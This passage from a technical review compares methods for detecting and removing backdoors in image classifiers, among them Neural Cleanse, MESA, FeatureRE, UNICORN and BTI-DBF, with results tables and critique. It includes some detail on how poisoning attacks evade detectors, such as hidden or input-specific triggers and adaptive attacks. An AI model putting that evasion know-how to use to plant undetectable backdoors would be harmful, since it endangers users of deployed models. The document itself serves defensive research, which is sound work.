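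Neural Cleanse detected all six backdoors in the original experiments, so this problem did not affect the repair results. In the benchmark, a poor average can mean that unlearning failed or that it never started. A defender could avoid the problem by repairing every label without waiting for detection. If the defender relies on detection, an attacker who hides a backdoor from the search also protects it from repair. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of backdoor triggers, lists multiple triggers, large triggers and input-specific labels as easy ways to get past Neural Cleanse.

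Wu and colleagues also tried the method on a vision transformer, a more recent type of network that divides an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. They started from a model already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned. Two of the attacks are new here. SIG adds a wave pattern to images of the target class without changing their labels. SSBA uses a trained encoder to hide a short text in each image, so the change in the pixels differs from image to image. The results, in per cent, were:

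| Attack | Clean accuracy before | After clean fine-tuning | After Neural Cleanse | ASR before | After clean fine-tuning | After Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.58 | 42.00 | 36.09 | 94.11 | 8.81 | 11.12 |
| Blended | 96.47 | 41.36 | 44.92 | 99.72 | 7.24 | 3.90 |
| Label-consistent | 86.87 | 33.03 | 40.68 | 99.84 | 16.40 | 11.17 |
| SIG | 87.01 | 44.46 | 87.01 | 92.60 | 0.78 | 92.60 |
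| SSBA | 96.30 | 45.35 | 46.24 | 97.58 | 7.62 | 8.17 |
| Input-Aware | 92.10 | 89.56 | 43.13 | 96.28 | 25.14 | 7.79 |

With SIG, Neural Cleanse left every figure unchanged to two decimal places, presumably because it missed the backdoor and never started the repair. In the other five models it lowered the ASR but also cut clean accuracy to between 36% and 46%. Clean fine-tuning reduced accuracy similarly in four of those five, so stamping is again unlikely to be the main cause. Wu and colleagues kept the settings they had used for convolutional networks, and these were probably unsuitable for the transformer.

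The low ASRs are therefore not much of a success, since a model that guessed among ten labels at random would have an ASR of about 10%. Neural Cleanse removed most of the trigger's effect on the BadNets model, whose robust accuracy (33.60%) was close to its clean accuracy (36.09%), but it left the model too inaccurate to be useful as a classifier.

To weigh removal against damage, the 2024 version of the benchmark uses a single score, the defence effectiveness rate:

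DER = ½ · [ 1 + (fall in ASR) − (fall in clean accuracy) ]

Both falls are fractions between 0 and 1, and a rise counts as zero. A model left alone scores 0.5. The original GTSRB repair would score 0.97, and clean fine-tuning of the same model would score 0.49, slightly less than leaving it alone. The ruined BadNets transformer would still score 0.62, so a DER above 0.5 doesn't guarantee a usable model.

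Wu and colleagues found that most defences had a high DER against BadNets, but a low DER against Blended on all four datasets. Most defences also scored lower on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger images than CIFAR-10. On datasets with more classes, models gave a larger share of triggered images a label that was neither the target nor the correct one, perhaps because there were more wrong labels available. Most of the original evidence for Neural Cleanse comes from BadNets triggers, which turned out to be among the easiest to remove.

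Their comparison across poisoning ratios is less favourable to stamping. On CIFAR-10, as the attacker poisoned more of the data, the ASR remaining after Neural Cleanse first rose and then dropped sharply, and the ASR after plain fine-tuning followed much the same course. If stamping added as much here as it did in the four original BadNets models, the two methods should differ more clearly.

The results for Neural Cleanse in this comparison can include models whose backdoor it failed to detect, so no images were stamped. Wu and colleagues also kept each method's settings the same across datasets and networks in the 2022 tests, which makes the comparison consistent but may leave a method performing far below its best. A fairer test of unlearning would give the defender the target label, so every run includes stamped images, and would train the clean-only control for the same number of epochs.

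## Is one reconstructed trigger enough?

A search returns one pattern, but a backdoored model usually responds to many. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) planted a 3-by-3-pixel trigger in a CIFAR-10 model and reconstructed it repeatedly from different random starting points. The patches varied between runs, and many had a higher attack success rate than the original trigger. Unlearning one pattern carries over mainly to others that activate the same neurons, so a repair can work against the reconstructed trigger and still leave the original active.

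### Why other patterns work

In *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020) trained ten road-sign models, each with its own 2-by-2 patch of random colours as the trigger. They searched each model for trigger patches from 50 starting points. All the patches they found were about equally effective, but only some resembled the true trigger. The patches for each model usually fell into four to six clusters.

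For each model, Harikumar and colleagues then picked the patch closest to the true trigger. On a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, the typical (root mean square) difference was 0.17. The closest of 50 patches with random colours would typically be about 0.25 away, so calling these patches almost identical to the originals, as they do, overstates the match. A defender couldn't pick out the closest patch, because she doesn't know the true trigger.

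Harikumar and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the other patterns are a side effect of poisoning. The model has to give the target label to two very different groups of images, real stop signs (the target class) and other signs with the patch. Training pushes it towards features that the groups share, so inputs that fall between them inside the network may also get the target label. Another likely reason is that ordinary poisoned data contains no correctly labelled images with a nearly correct patch, so nothing in training teaches the model to ignore such patches. WaNet and Input-Aware do train on such images, so their models should respond to fewer patterns.

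Alternative triggers can look nothing like the original trigger. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) smoothed a backdoored ImageNet model by averaging its answers over noisy copies of each image, then made adversarial examples for the smoothed model. The examples contained conspicuous coloured regions, which a person cropped or turned into plain colour patches. In a five-class BadNets model, two of these patches had attack success rates of 89.2% and 85.8%, compared with 72.6% for the true trigger. Patches made in the same way for clean models caused few errors.

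A search may also return a pattern unrelated to the planted backdoor. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) hypothesizes that models trained normally on clean data often contain "natural backdoors". The patches that Tao and colleagues found in clean ImageNet models fit this hypothesis. Harikumar and colleagues, however, found no patch within their size limit that made a clean model give all images the same label.

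The Neural Cleanse search returns only one patch because it adjusts a single mask and pattern from one starting point. Once that patch works, the search mostly shrinks it, and the loss does not reward finding a second one.

A defender can repeat the search after each repair, train on many triggers drawn from a learned distribution, or train a generator that makes a separate trigger for each image.

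### Repeating the search after each repair

Wang and colleagues tested repeated rounds of reconstruction and unlearning on models with several triggers. They trained a GTSRB model to respond to nine white 4-by-4 squares, one in each corner, one at each edge and one in the centre. All nine had the same target label, and each had an ASR above 90%. One round disabled only one trigger. After three rounds, the ASR of all nine was below 5%. In similar tests, repeated rounds brought the ASR of every trigger below 1% on MNIST, 5% on YouTube Face and 4% on PubFig.

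Three rounds were enough for nine triggers, so at least one of the later rounds must have weakened several at once. The squares differed only in position, and a convolutional network applies the same filters across the image, so training on one square may partly carry over to others. Nine triggers with different shapes and colours could take more rounds, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

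If the triggers have different target labels, one round may be enough, because the defender already runs a separate search for each label. When Wang and colleagues planted a trigger for every label in a GTSRB model, unlearning all the reconstructed triggers reduced the average ASR to 2.83%.

Each round requires a new search and more fine-tuning. For YouTube Face, three searches would take about four hours even with the early-stopping shortcut. Harikumar and colleagues needed more than nine hours to scan ten GTSRB models with Neural Cleanse, or nearly an hour per model per round. Their own search took about two hours for all ten. It looks for a patch that makes a model's outputs as similar as possible across images, regardless of which label the model predicts, so it runs once per model instead of once for each of the 43 labels.

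Repeated fine-tuning may also reduce clean accuracy, but Wang and colleagues give no figure for the nine-trigger repair.

The defender also has to decide when to stop. She can stop once no label has an unusually small mask, but this outlier test misses large triggers. Passing it would not rule out other triggers either, since *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports alternative triggers that still worked after unlearning had reduced the original trigger's ASR to chance.

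### Learning a distribution without examples

Qiao and colleagues address a different failure, in which the attacker plants one trigger but the model responds to a range of patterns. They try to learn that range, which they call the valid trigger distribution, and train the model on many patterns drawn from it.

Generative models usually learn from examples, but the defender has no examples of valid triggers. She also can't try every possible patch, because even a 3-by-3 colour patch consists of 27 numbers, which allow too many combinations. But she can compute a score F(Δ) for any patch Δ by stamping it on clean images and averaging the probability that the model assigns to the target label.

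Their method, the max-entropy staircase approximator (MESA), sets several thresholds on this score. For each threshold β, a small generator network G turns a list of random numbers z into a patch. G should produce every patch in its range, meaning those that score above β, equally often. With thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, a patch scoring 0.95 is in all three generators' ranges, while one scoring 0.6 is in only one. Adding the generators together, each weighted by the size of its range, gives a staircase that is highest where F is highest. Qiao and colleagues prove that the staircase approaches F as the number of thresholds grows, provided each generator covers its range evenly.

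To train a generator, they minimise

max(0, β − F(G(z))) − α·Î

The first term is zero for any patch that scores above β, so there is no further push towards the single most effective patch. The second term rewards variety. To compute it, a second network T takes a patch and a list of random numbers and learns to give high values to matched pairs, in which the list produced the patch, and low values to mismatched ones. Then

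Î = average of T over matched pairs − log(average of e^T over mismatched pairs)

If G produced the same patch for every z, T could not distinguish matched pairs from mismatched ones, and Î would be at most zero. The more the patches vary with z, the higher Î can be. Qiao and colleagues treat Î as an estimate of the patches' entropy, a measure of how widely they are spread. Their derivation is not strictly valid for continuous values, so it is safer to treat Î as a score for variety.

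The weight α balances the two terms. The generator produced only a few distinct patches with α at 0, and spread them so widely with α at 10 that their average ASR was low. Qiao and colleagues used 0.1 in their main experiments. They dropped the exact weighting of the staircase and used either a single generator or an equal mixture of three.

### Retraining on many draws

To find the target label, the defender trains a generator for every label and checks which generators produce effective patches. The patches' average attack success rate was always above 94.3% for the true target and below 5.8% for the other nine labels.

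She then fine-tunes the model much as in Neural Cleanse, but draws new patches at each step. She stamps them at random positions on a small share r of the images. Qiao and colleagues set r to 1%, compared with 20% in Neural Cleanse. They had 8,000 images for the repair, so only about 80 carried a patch in each of the ten epochs.

They tested the method on black-and-white 3-by-3 triggers. There are 2⁹ = 512 such patterns, but only 51 remain after leaving out rotations, reflections and colour inversions of the others. They planted each one in its own copy of a ResNet-18 model, and the average attack success rate (ASR) was 98.7%.

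With the threshold β set to 0.9, MESA reduced the true trigger's attack success rate (ASR) to 3.4% on average and 5.9% in the worst case. Retraining with the true trigger gave an average of 2.4%. The other thresholds and the mixture also kept the ASR below 9.1% for every trigger, which matters because a real defender cannot measure which threshold works best. Qiao and colleagues saw no loss of clean accuracy. For randomly coloured triggers, the average ASR after repair was about 2% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

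For comparison, they repaired each model ten times with a single reconstructed patch, running a new search for the patch each time. On some triggers this worked about as well as MESA. On others the results varied greatly between runs, and the worst run left an attack success rate of over 51%. One model with a checkerboard trigger responded to the checkerboard, its inverse and patterns in between, a range that a single patch cannot represent.

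The comparison does not show that the learned distribution caused the improvement. Each single-patch repair used one of ten patches found in separate searches. According to the appendix, the mixture repair used ten different patches in total. Qiao and colleagues did not retrain a model on all ten separately found patches together, so the improvement may come from using ten patches instead of one. The single-patch method was also only an imitation of Neural Cleanse, because it optimised the colours of a 3-by-3 patch without a mask.

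This missing test also matters for compute. Each generator took 50 epochs to train and each separate patch took five, so ten patch searches need as many epochs as one generator and don't require the second network. Finding the target label among ten classes takes ten generators, or 500 epochs, before the repair starts. Varied patches can also be collected with the loss that Hu and colleagues used to make each new candidate differ from earlier ones. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* credits this loss with helping detection, which is a different test from removal.

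MESA also assumes that the defender knows the trigger's approximate size, and all the repairs used 3-by-3 patches. Sun and colleagues tried MESA on ImageNet models with 30-by-30 triggers, which consist of 2,700 numbers each. Across six models, MESA's patches had ASRs of 36% to 65%, while the true triggers had 59% to 94%. They were comparing MESA with their own method, and they tested the patches as attacks, not for repair. Still, patches that often fail to activate the backdoor would probably make weak training examples.

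*DeepInspect* (Chen et al., 2019) also learns a distribution of triggers and uses it to repair the model. The method is black-box, meaning it learns the distribution by querying the model.

### Making a trigger for each image

Neural Cleanse and MESA both produce patches that the defender can paste on any image. A fixed patch is the wrong form for an attack like Input-Aware, whose trigger differs from image to image. More rounds or draws would not help if every candidate is still a fixed patch.

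A defender can instead train a generator that takes an image and returns a pattern or an altered version of the image. She adjusts the generator's weights until the model gives the altered images the target label. MESA's generator takes only random numbers, so its patches vary between draws but do not depend on the image. A generator that takes only the image can imitate a trigger that changes with the image. But it normally returns the same pattern each time for a given image, so it may still find only one of several planted triggers.

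The generator is another network to train. Its outputs may also be ordinary adversarial examples, as with THTP's separate search on each image, so it needs a further constraint to tie them to the backdoor.

Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2020) generate their patterns in *GangSweep* with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. They found that these patterns moved images far in the model's feature space (the values it computes at an internal layer) and that the shift varied little. They report that the method needs no training data and works against multiple triggers and triggers that change form.

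A generator can also be combined with repeated rounds. Xu and colleagues, for example, alternate between updating the generator and updating the model, so each new set of triggers comes from the partly repaired model.

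## How are triggers reconstructed when they are not fixed patches?

A defender who doesn't assume that the trigger is a fixed patch needs another property of backdoors to restrict her search. Three methods use properties of backdoors in the model's feature space. FeatureRE and UNICORN still produce an altered image, while a method from November 2025 reconstructs only the change that the trigger causes in the features.

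### What a mask and a pattern cannot express

A mask m and pattern Δ cannot reproduce a warp, because the stamping formula, x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ, computes each new pixel from the old pixel in the same place, with the same m and Δ for every image. Suppose a pixel is 0.5 in two images, and the pixel to its left is 0.2 in one and 0.9 in the other. A warp that moves this part of the image one pixel to the right changes the 0.5 to 0.2 in the first image and to 0.9 in the second, whereas the formula gives the same value in both.

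Stamping every image with the same m and Δ also can't reproduce a filter that raises contrast or the rounding in BppAttack. If the same pixel differs by 0.1 between two images, it differs by (1 − m)·0.1 after stamping, which is never more than 0.1. Raising contrast increases such differences, and so does rounding two similar colours to different levels. Input-Aware needs a different Δ for each image.

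The Blended trigger does fit the formula, with m equal to α at every pixel and Δ equal to the second image, but its mask incurs a large size penalty. When α is 0.2, the mask for a 32-by-32 image has a norm of about 205, compared with 16 for the white square.

### FeatureRE: a few features that decide the label

A backdoor works on nearly any picture, so the features that respond to the trigger must outweigh the other features. Zhenting Wang and colleagues built FeatureRE on this observation (*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, 2022). FeatureRE searches for a small set of features, and a value for each, that make the model give the target label regardless of the other features.

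It splits the model in two. The first part, h, turns an image into features a = h(x), and the second part, g, turns the features into a label. The split normally comes at the last convolutional layer. A mask m selects some of the features, and t now stands for their values, not for the target label. Together they define the set

H = {a : m·a = m·t}

If the mask contains only zeros and ones, H contains every combination of features that matches t where the mask is 1, with any values for the other features. If a model had three features and the mask selected only the third, with a value of 5, H would contain all points (a₁, a₂, 5), which form a plane. Wang and colleagues call H a hyperplane, although it is one only when the mask selects a single feature.

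They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 models with six kinds of backdoor, including BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware. In each model, they selected the 3% of neurons that mattered most to the backdoor and plotted the overall strength of their response. Most triggered images had similar values and formed a flat layer in the plot, while clean images did not. The definition of H requires more than this, because two images can produce the same overall response while the individual neurons respond differently.

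### How FeatureRE searches

Searching for m and t alone could return feature values that no image produces, since features have no natural range as pixels do. FeatureRE therefore also trains a generator F, which takes an image and returns an altered version. The values t are the averages of the selected features over the altered images, so they always come from actual inputs. For a candidate label k, the search looks for the F and m that minimise

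ℓ(k, g((1 − m)·a + m·t))

where a contains the features of a clean image. The loss is low if the model gives label k after the selected features have been overwritten with t.

Without further limits, F could turn any input into a picture of the target class, or the mask m could overwrite every feature. Wang and colleagues cap the mean squared difference between F(x) and x at 0.15 on normalised pixels. On CIFAR-10, this allows a typical change of about 20 colour levels out of 255. The mask can cover at most 5% of the features. The selected features must also be nearly the same for all altered images, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25. This makes it harder for F to cause the misclassification in a different way on each image.

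Each round updates F and then m, and a penalty applies whenever a limit is exceeded. FeatureRE flags label k if overwriting the features makes the model predict k on more than 80% of images. A further check, taken from other work, separates planted triggers from patterns that would also fool a clean model. The 80% test uses the overwritten features, and the loss does not directly require the altered image F(x) to fool the whole model. A defender who wants to use these images for unlearning would have to check that they do.

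### How well FeatureRE detects backdoors

Wang and colleagues tested 20 backdoored and 20 clean CIFAR-10 models for each attack, using ten clean images per class. FeatureRE classified 98% of the models correctly for BadNets, 93% for an Instagram filter, 93% for WaNet and 95% for Input-Aware. K-arm classified 100% correctly for BadNets, but only 73% for WaNet, 55% for Input-Aware and 50% for the filter, where it missed all 20 backdoored models.

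Accuracy was lower on the label-consistent attack, at 85%. Wang and colleagues suspect that this attack mixes the trigger's features with those of the target class. Splitting the model at its ninth convolutional layer instead of its last also lowered average accuracy, from 94.75% to 86.5%. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) offers a possible reason. It finds that, for most attacks, the features of triggered images overlap less with those of real target-class images in deeper layers. Input-Aware and BppAttack are exceptions, though FeatureRE still detected 19 of the 20 Input-Aware models it was tested on.

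An attacker who knows how FeatureRE works can train the model so that the trigger's effect depends on the other features. This cut FeatureRE's accuracy to 65%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. But compared with ordinary BadNets, the attack also lowered clean accuracy from 94.34% to 87.36% and the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.98% to 93.67%.

With K-arm's scheduling, a scan took about nine minutes on CIFAR-10 and two and a half hours on a 200-class version of ImageNet.

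### FeatureRE repairs by flipping features

FeatureRE reverses the sign of every feature that the mask selects, so aᵢ becomes −aᵢ. It leaves the weights unchanged instead of fine-tuning the model on stamped images. It applies the flip to all inputs because the defender can't tell which ones carry a trigger.

Suppose g is only a final layer that multiplies features by weights. If a trigger raises one feature to 10, and that feature's weight for the target label is 0.5, the feature adds 5 to the target's score before the flip and subtracts 5 after it. On a clean image where the feature is close to zero, the flip barely changes the scores.

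The results, in per cent, were:

| Dataset and attack | Clean accuracy, before and after | ASR, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, WaNet | 99.22, 99.20 | 94.52, 0.63 |
| GTSRB, WaNet | 99.02, 98.42 | 99.70, 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, filter | 91.30, 91.26 | 98.98, 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 91.84, 91.79 | 98.17, 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, Input-Aware | 91.62, 91.43 | 92.44, 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent | 93.51, 92.94 | 86.94, 2.62 |
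| CIFAR-10, SIG | 93.73, 93.47 | 99.09, 1.22 |

These ASRs are very low, with almost no loss of clean accuracy, which suggests that the mask finds features the backdoor depends on. But the mask has to be large enough. When it covered only 1% of the features, the ASR on WaNet models stayed at 57.75%.

The ASR is less informative than usual for this kind of repair. The more strongly an image activates the flipped features, the further the target's score falls, so the model will rarely choose the target label. But the flip also changes the other labels' scores. If the same feature has a weight of −0.1 for "ship", its contribution to that score goes from −1 to +1. The model could then avoid the target label and still misclassify the image. Wang and colleagues do not report robust accuracy, which would show how often the repaired model classifies triggered images correctly.

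The experiment also does not test unlearning. The flip uses only the mask, and the images made by F are not used after the search.

### UNICORN: choosing the space for the mask

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, return to a mask and a pattern, but apply them to a different description of the image:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·t)

The function φ rewrites the image in another form, and φ⁻¹ turns the result back into pixels. For an ordinary patch, φ leaves the image as it is. A filter that gives every picture the same orange tint changes each pixel by a different amount, but if φ describes pixels by hue, saturation and brightness, the trigger t is one fixed hue and the mask m only has to select the hue values. The defender doesn't know which form suits the attacker's trigger, so UNICORN trains one network to act as φ and another as φ⁻¹ while it searches for m and t.

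The formula can express any alteration of an image, including one that draws the target class. For example, let φ attach a switch, set to 0, to each image, and let φ⁻¹ warp the image when the switch is 1 and leave it alone when it is 0. The warp is then a "pattern" of size one, since the mask only has to select the switch and the pattern only has to set it to 1. Because the formula rules out so little, finding the backdoor depends mainly on the limits that Wang and colleagues add.

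UNICORN requires the two networks to reproduce an unstamped image almost exactly, and the mask to cover at most 10% of the new representation. The stamped image must score above 0.85 on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. The last requirement, which resembles FeatureRE's, is that the model still gives the target label when a small set of internal features from a stamped image is combined with the remaining features of a different clean image. Wang and colleagues tried this on a model with a patch backdoor, using the features that responded most to the true trigger, and the model gave the target label 95.32% of the time.

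Unlike FeatureRE, UNICORN also runs the stamped image through the whole model and penalises the image if the model gives a label other than the target. The search therefore directly optimises images that a defender could use for unlearning.

### How well UNICORN's triggers work

The table shows the percentage of unseen CIFAR-10 images on which each method's reconstructed triggers produced the target label. The true triggers all worked more than 95% of the time.

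| True trigger | Neural Cleanse | K-arm | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.40 | 89.47 | 99.61 |
| Blended | 90.75 | 88.24 | 99.74 |
| SIG | 89.69 | 91.32 | 99.17 |
| 1977 filter | 63.63 | 65.28 | 96.54 |
| Kelvin filter | 67.46 | 63.54 | 94.57 |
| Moon filter | 73.93 | 72.93 | 97.50 |
| WaNet | 61.90 | 62.50 | 99.95 |
| BppAttack | 55.83 | 59.84 | 99.33 |

The older methods do worst on filters, warps and rounding, as expected from the limits of the stamping formula. UNICORN averaged 95.60% across nine network designs, eight attacks and two datasets. The attacks did not include Input-Aware, so there is no result for triggers designed to differ from image to image.

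Wang and colleagues also added the requirement on internal features to Neural Cleanse, without the learned representation. On the 1977 filter, this raised the success rate only from 63.63% to 70.35%. Removing the requirement from UNICORN lowered its average from 94.25% to 64.56% on one network, so both the requirement and the learned representation seem necessary. The drop is surprisingly large, because removing a restriction should make the target label easier to reach. The search used only ten images per class, so without the restriction it may have found alterations that worked on those images but not on new ones.

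UNICORN flags a label if the reconstructed trigger works on more than 90% of images. On sets of 20 backdoored and 20 clean models, it correctly classified 95% of models for patches, 97.5% for the 1977 filter and 92.5% for WaNet. Neural Cleanse scored 95%, 52.5% and 67.5% respectively. UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

For unlearning, the reconstructed trigger's success rate matters less than how much the features it activates overlap with those the true trigger activates. Wang and colleagues measured this overlap by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of features are proportional. On one network, the similarity was 0.88 for a patch, 0.80 for WaNet, 0.72 for the 1977 filter and 0.69 for BppAttack. These figures are hard to judge because they give no comparison with clean images, which might also score well above zero.

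The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* calls UNICORN a robust solution for analysing and defending against backdoors. Experiments by Wang and colleagues support this for reconstructing triggers and detecting backdoors, but they did not repair any models.

### Reconstructing only the change in the features

If unlearning depends on what the trigger does to the features, the defender may not need to reconstruct the trigger as an image. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) estimate the trigger-activated change, which is the difference between a neuron's activation with and without the trigger. They estimate it only in the second-to-last layer, whose output they call the latent representation.

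For each label k, they look for the shortest list of numbers s that makes the model give every clean image label k when added to its features. If wₖ contains the final layer's weights for label k, and aᵢ the features of image i, they minimise ½‖s‖² subject to

(wₖ − wⱼ)·(aᵢ + s) ≥ 0

for every image i and every other label j. This says that label k must score at least as high as every rival. (The formula leaves out the constant that the final layer adds to each score.)

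Consider a hypothetical model with two features and two labels, where wₖ − wⱼ = (3, 4). Suppose label k trails label j by 10 points on one image and by 20 on another. To close both gaps, the shift must raise k's score relative to j's by at least 20. The shortest such shift is (2.4, 3.2), which has length 4. If backdoor training had reduced the second image's gap to 10, a shift of length 2 would be enough. The image with the largest gap determines the shift's length, so one unusual image in the clean set could make the shift longer.

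If this problem has any solution, it has a single best one, so the result doesn't depend on a random starting point, unlike in a pixel search. A solution is guaranteed if the labels' weight differences are independent, which requires at least as many features as labels.

### Is the shortest shift the right one?

A faint trigger can cause a large change inside the network, and the triggers reconstructed in *GangSweep* moved images far in feature space. Iwahana and colleagues therefore can't conclude that the true change must be small just because attackers keep their triggers inconspicuous. Even if the shortest shift is too short, it could still point in the right direction, and Iwahana and colleagues find that it correlates strongly with the true change across neurons.

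Backdoor training tends to bring other images closer to the target class, so the target's shift should be unusually short. The method subtracts the mean shift length from each label's shift length, divides by the standard deviation and flags labels whose scores fall below a threshold. On CIFAR-10, the target scored between −2.35 and −2.92 across six attacks, while no other label scored below −0.55. The lowest label in a clean model scored −1.48.

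The threshold depends on the dataset. It was −2 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but −3.5 for Tiny ImageNet, where a clean model's lowest label scored −2.45 and would have raised a false alarm at −2. Part of the reason is that a score calculated this way can't fall below −3 with ten labels, however extreme the outlier, but can reach about −14 with 200. A defender with a new dataset would need clean models, or some other guide, to choose a threshold.

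### Fine-tuning on shifted features

To repair the model, Iwahana and colleagues minimise

ℓ(y, g(a)) + β·ℓ(y, g(a + s))

where y is the correct label, g is now only the final layer, and s is the target label's shift. This is the unlearning loss from Neural Cleanse with shifted features in place of stamped images. They use 5% of the training data, train for 50 epochs and keep s fixed.

The closest thing to a control is Fine-Pruning, which disables the neurons least active on clean images before fine-tuning. They ran it for the same number of epochs at the same learning rate. LIRA, which is new here, is an attack that learns to generate faint triggers. The ASR after repair, in per cent, was:

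| Attack | CIFAR-10, Fine-Pruning | CIFAR-10, shifted features | GTSRB, Fine-Pruning | GTSRB, shifted features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00 | 10.88 | 100.00 | 6.78 |
| Trojan Attack | 2.11 | 0.98 | 99.99 | 0.49 |
| Blended | 13.96 | 1.69 | 97.84 | 7.06 |
| WaNet | 0.79 | 0.52 | 10.79 | 0.00 |
| Input-Aware | 0.32 | 0.38 | 75.58 | 0.00 |
| LIRA | 0.24 | 0.11 | 7.99 | 0.00 |

On CIFAR-10, Fine-Pruning also removed WaNet, Input-Aware and LIRA, so those results are weak evidence that shifting the features helps. GTSRB gives better evidence, because the shifted features beat Fine-Pruning on all six attacks, by a wide margin on four. The method performs worst against BadNets on CIFAR-10, even though pixel methods handle that kind of trigger best.

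Repair lowered average clean accuracy from 93.73% to 92.24% on CIFAR-10, from 94.23% to 93.94% on GTSRB, and from 62.16% to 58.88% on Tiny ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet, the average attack success rate after repair was 0.41%. The method also needs enough clean data. With 1% of the GTSRB training set instead of 5%, it still removed the backdoors, but clean accuracy dropped to 70.17%.

Reconstruction added little on CIFAR-10 but a great deal on GTSRB, compared with the trigger-free method of Zhu, Wei and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the trigger-free method left an average ASR of 2.02%, against 2.43% for the shift. On GTSRB, it left an average of 34.09%, including 100% for BadNets, while the shift left 2.39%.

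Iwahana and colleagues also tried the repair without identifying the target label, using the shift of a randomly chosen label at each training step. The average ASR was still below 5% on all three datasets. Compared with using the target's shift, clean accuracy was 1.6 points lower on CIFAR-10, almost the same on GTSRB and 5.1 points lower on Tiny ImageNet. A defender who doesn't trust the detection step could therefore skip it, with some loss of accuracy. Using random labels might also help when there are several target labels, which the method does not yet handle, but they did not test this.

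Disabling the neurons with the largest shifts, instead of fine-tuning on them, left an average ASR of 46.02% on CIFAR-10. FeatureRE flips neurons instead and did far better on its own set of models, possibly because flipping a neuron turns its support for the target label into a penalty, while disabling it only removes that support.

### What each method gives the defender

| | FeatureRE | UNICORN | Iwahana and colleagues |
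|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed form of the trigger | A small image change that gives a few features nearly fixed values | A mask and pattern in a learned representation | One shift of the final features, shared by all images |
| Search over classes | Every class pair in principle, shortened by K-arm | Every label | Every label, with a small calculation for each |
| Output | Altered images and a feature mask | Altered images | A shift in features, with no image |
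| Repair tested | Flipping features | None | Fine-tuning on shifted features |

All three methods still consider every class, but they require very different amounts of computation. FeatureRE and UNICORN train image generators during the search. To find the shift, the defender runs her clean images through the model once, then solves a problem with one fewer unknown than there are labels, or nine unknowns for CIFAR-10.

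An altered image may be worth the extra work because the defender can look at it and use it to train every layer that helps the model recognise the trigger. The shift enters only at the end of the network, so the earlier layers never process anything like the trigger during the repair. They may still respond to the trigger even after the final layer has learned to ignore that response.

Neither the FeatureRE paper nor the UNICORN paper includes an experiment that fine-tunes a model on the method's altered images, so neither shows whether those images are good enough for unlearning. Xu and colleagues later tested both methods against their own method.

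## What is gained by separating benign features before reconstructing the trigger?

FeatureRE and UNICORN search for the features that a trigger changes, although the defender has no triggered images to learn from. She does have clean images, so she could first find the benign features, which help the model classify those images correctly, and then look for a trigger that changes the other features. Xu and colleagues built BTI-DBF (backdoor trigger inversion via decoupling benign features) on this idea.

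### Finding the benign features

BTI-DBF splits the model into h and g at the last convolutional layer, as FeatureRE does, and a = h(x) again stands for the features. A ResNet-18 has 8,192 of them on CIFAR-10. A mask m assigns each of them a value from 0 to 1. The defender leaves the model's weights alone and looks for the m that minimises

ℓ(y, g(m·a)) − ℓ(y, g((1 − m)·a))

summed over her clean images, where y is the correct label. The first term is small if the model can classify the images from the selected features. The second term has a minus sign, so the total falls as the model does worse with the remaining features.

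Suppose a model has two features and two labels. The first feature adds its value to the score for "stop sign", and the second adds twice its value to the score for "speed limit". A clean stop sign has the features (6, 1), so the model scores the labels 6 and 2 and classifies the sign correctly. With the mask (1, 0), the first feature alone gives the right answer (6 against 0), while the second gives the wrong one (0 against 2), and the formula gives about −2.1. With the mask (1, 1), no features remain for the second term, so both labels get a probability of 50% there, and the formula gives about −0.7. The search therefore selects (1, 0) and treats the second feature as a possible part of a backdoor.

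Every mask value starts at 0. If a feature is zero on all the clean images, its mask value affects neither loss and stays at 0, so the feature also counts as a possible part of a backdoor. This is useful if the backdoor relies on neurons that are inactive on clean images.

Unlike FeatureRE's mask, this one has no fixed size limit. In *Author Response (Reviewer pvdL)*, Xu and colleagues say they use fractional mask values because they don't assume that each neuron serves only ordinary classification or only the backdoor.

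### Reconstructing the trigger without a target label

The defender then holds the mask fixed and trains a generator G to alter images. She minimises

‖(h(x) − h(G(x)))·m‖ − ‖(h(x) − h(G(x)))·(1 − m)‖

while keeping the distance between x and G(x) below a bound τ. The first term keeps the benign features as they were, and the second rewards changes to the rest. If an altered image exceeds the bound, the training step only brings it closer to the original. Xu and colleagues set τ to 0.3. In their tests, values between 0.2 and 0.3 worked best.

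BTI-DBF's two formulas, unlike the Neural Cleanse loss, don't contain a candidate target label, so one search is enough however many labels the model has. The defender then finds the target label by running the altered images through the model and seeing which label comes up most often. The search took about 60 seconds on CIFAR-10 with one RTX 3090 Ti graphics card. Pixel took more than three times as long, and UNICORN took more than 20 times as long. These times don't include the repair.

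The formulas don't guarantee that the generator finds the backdoor, because it could instead change features that neither the backdoor nor ordinary classification depends on. The method works if activating the backdoor is the easiest way to change the remaining features a lot while changing the picture only a little.

### Unlearning the altered images

To repair the model, the defender fixes the generator and adjusts the model's weights to minimise

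ℓ(y, f(x)) + ℓ(y, f(G(x))) + ‖h(x) − h(G(x))‖

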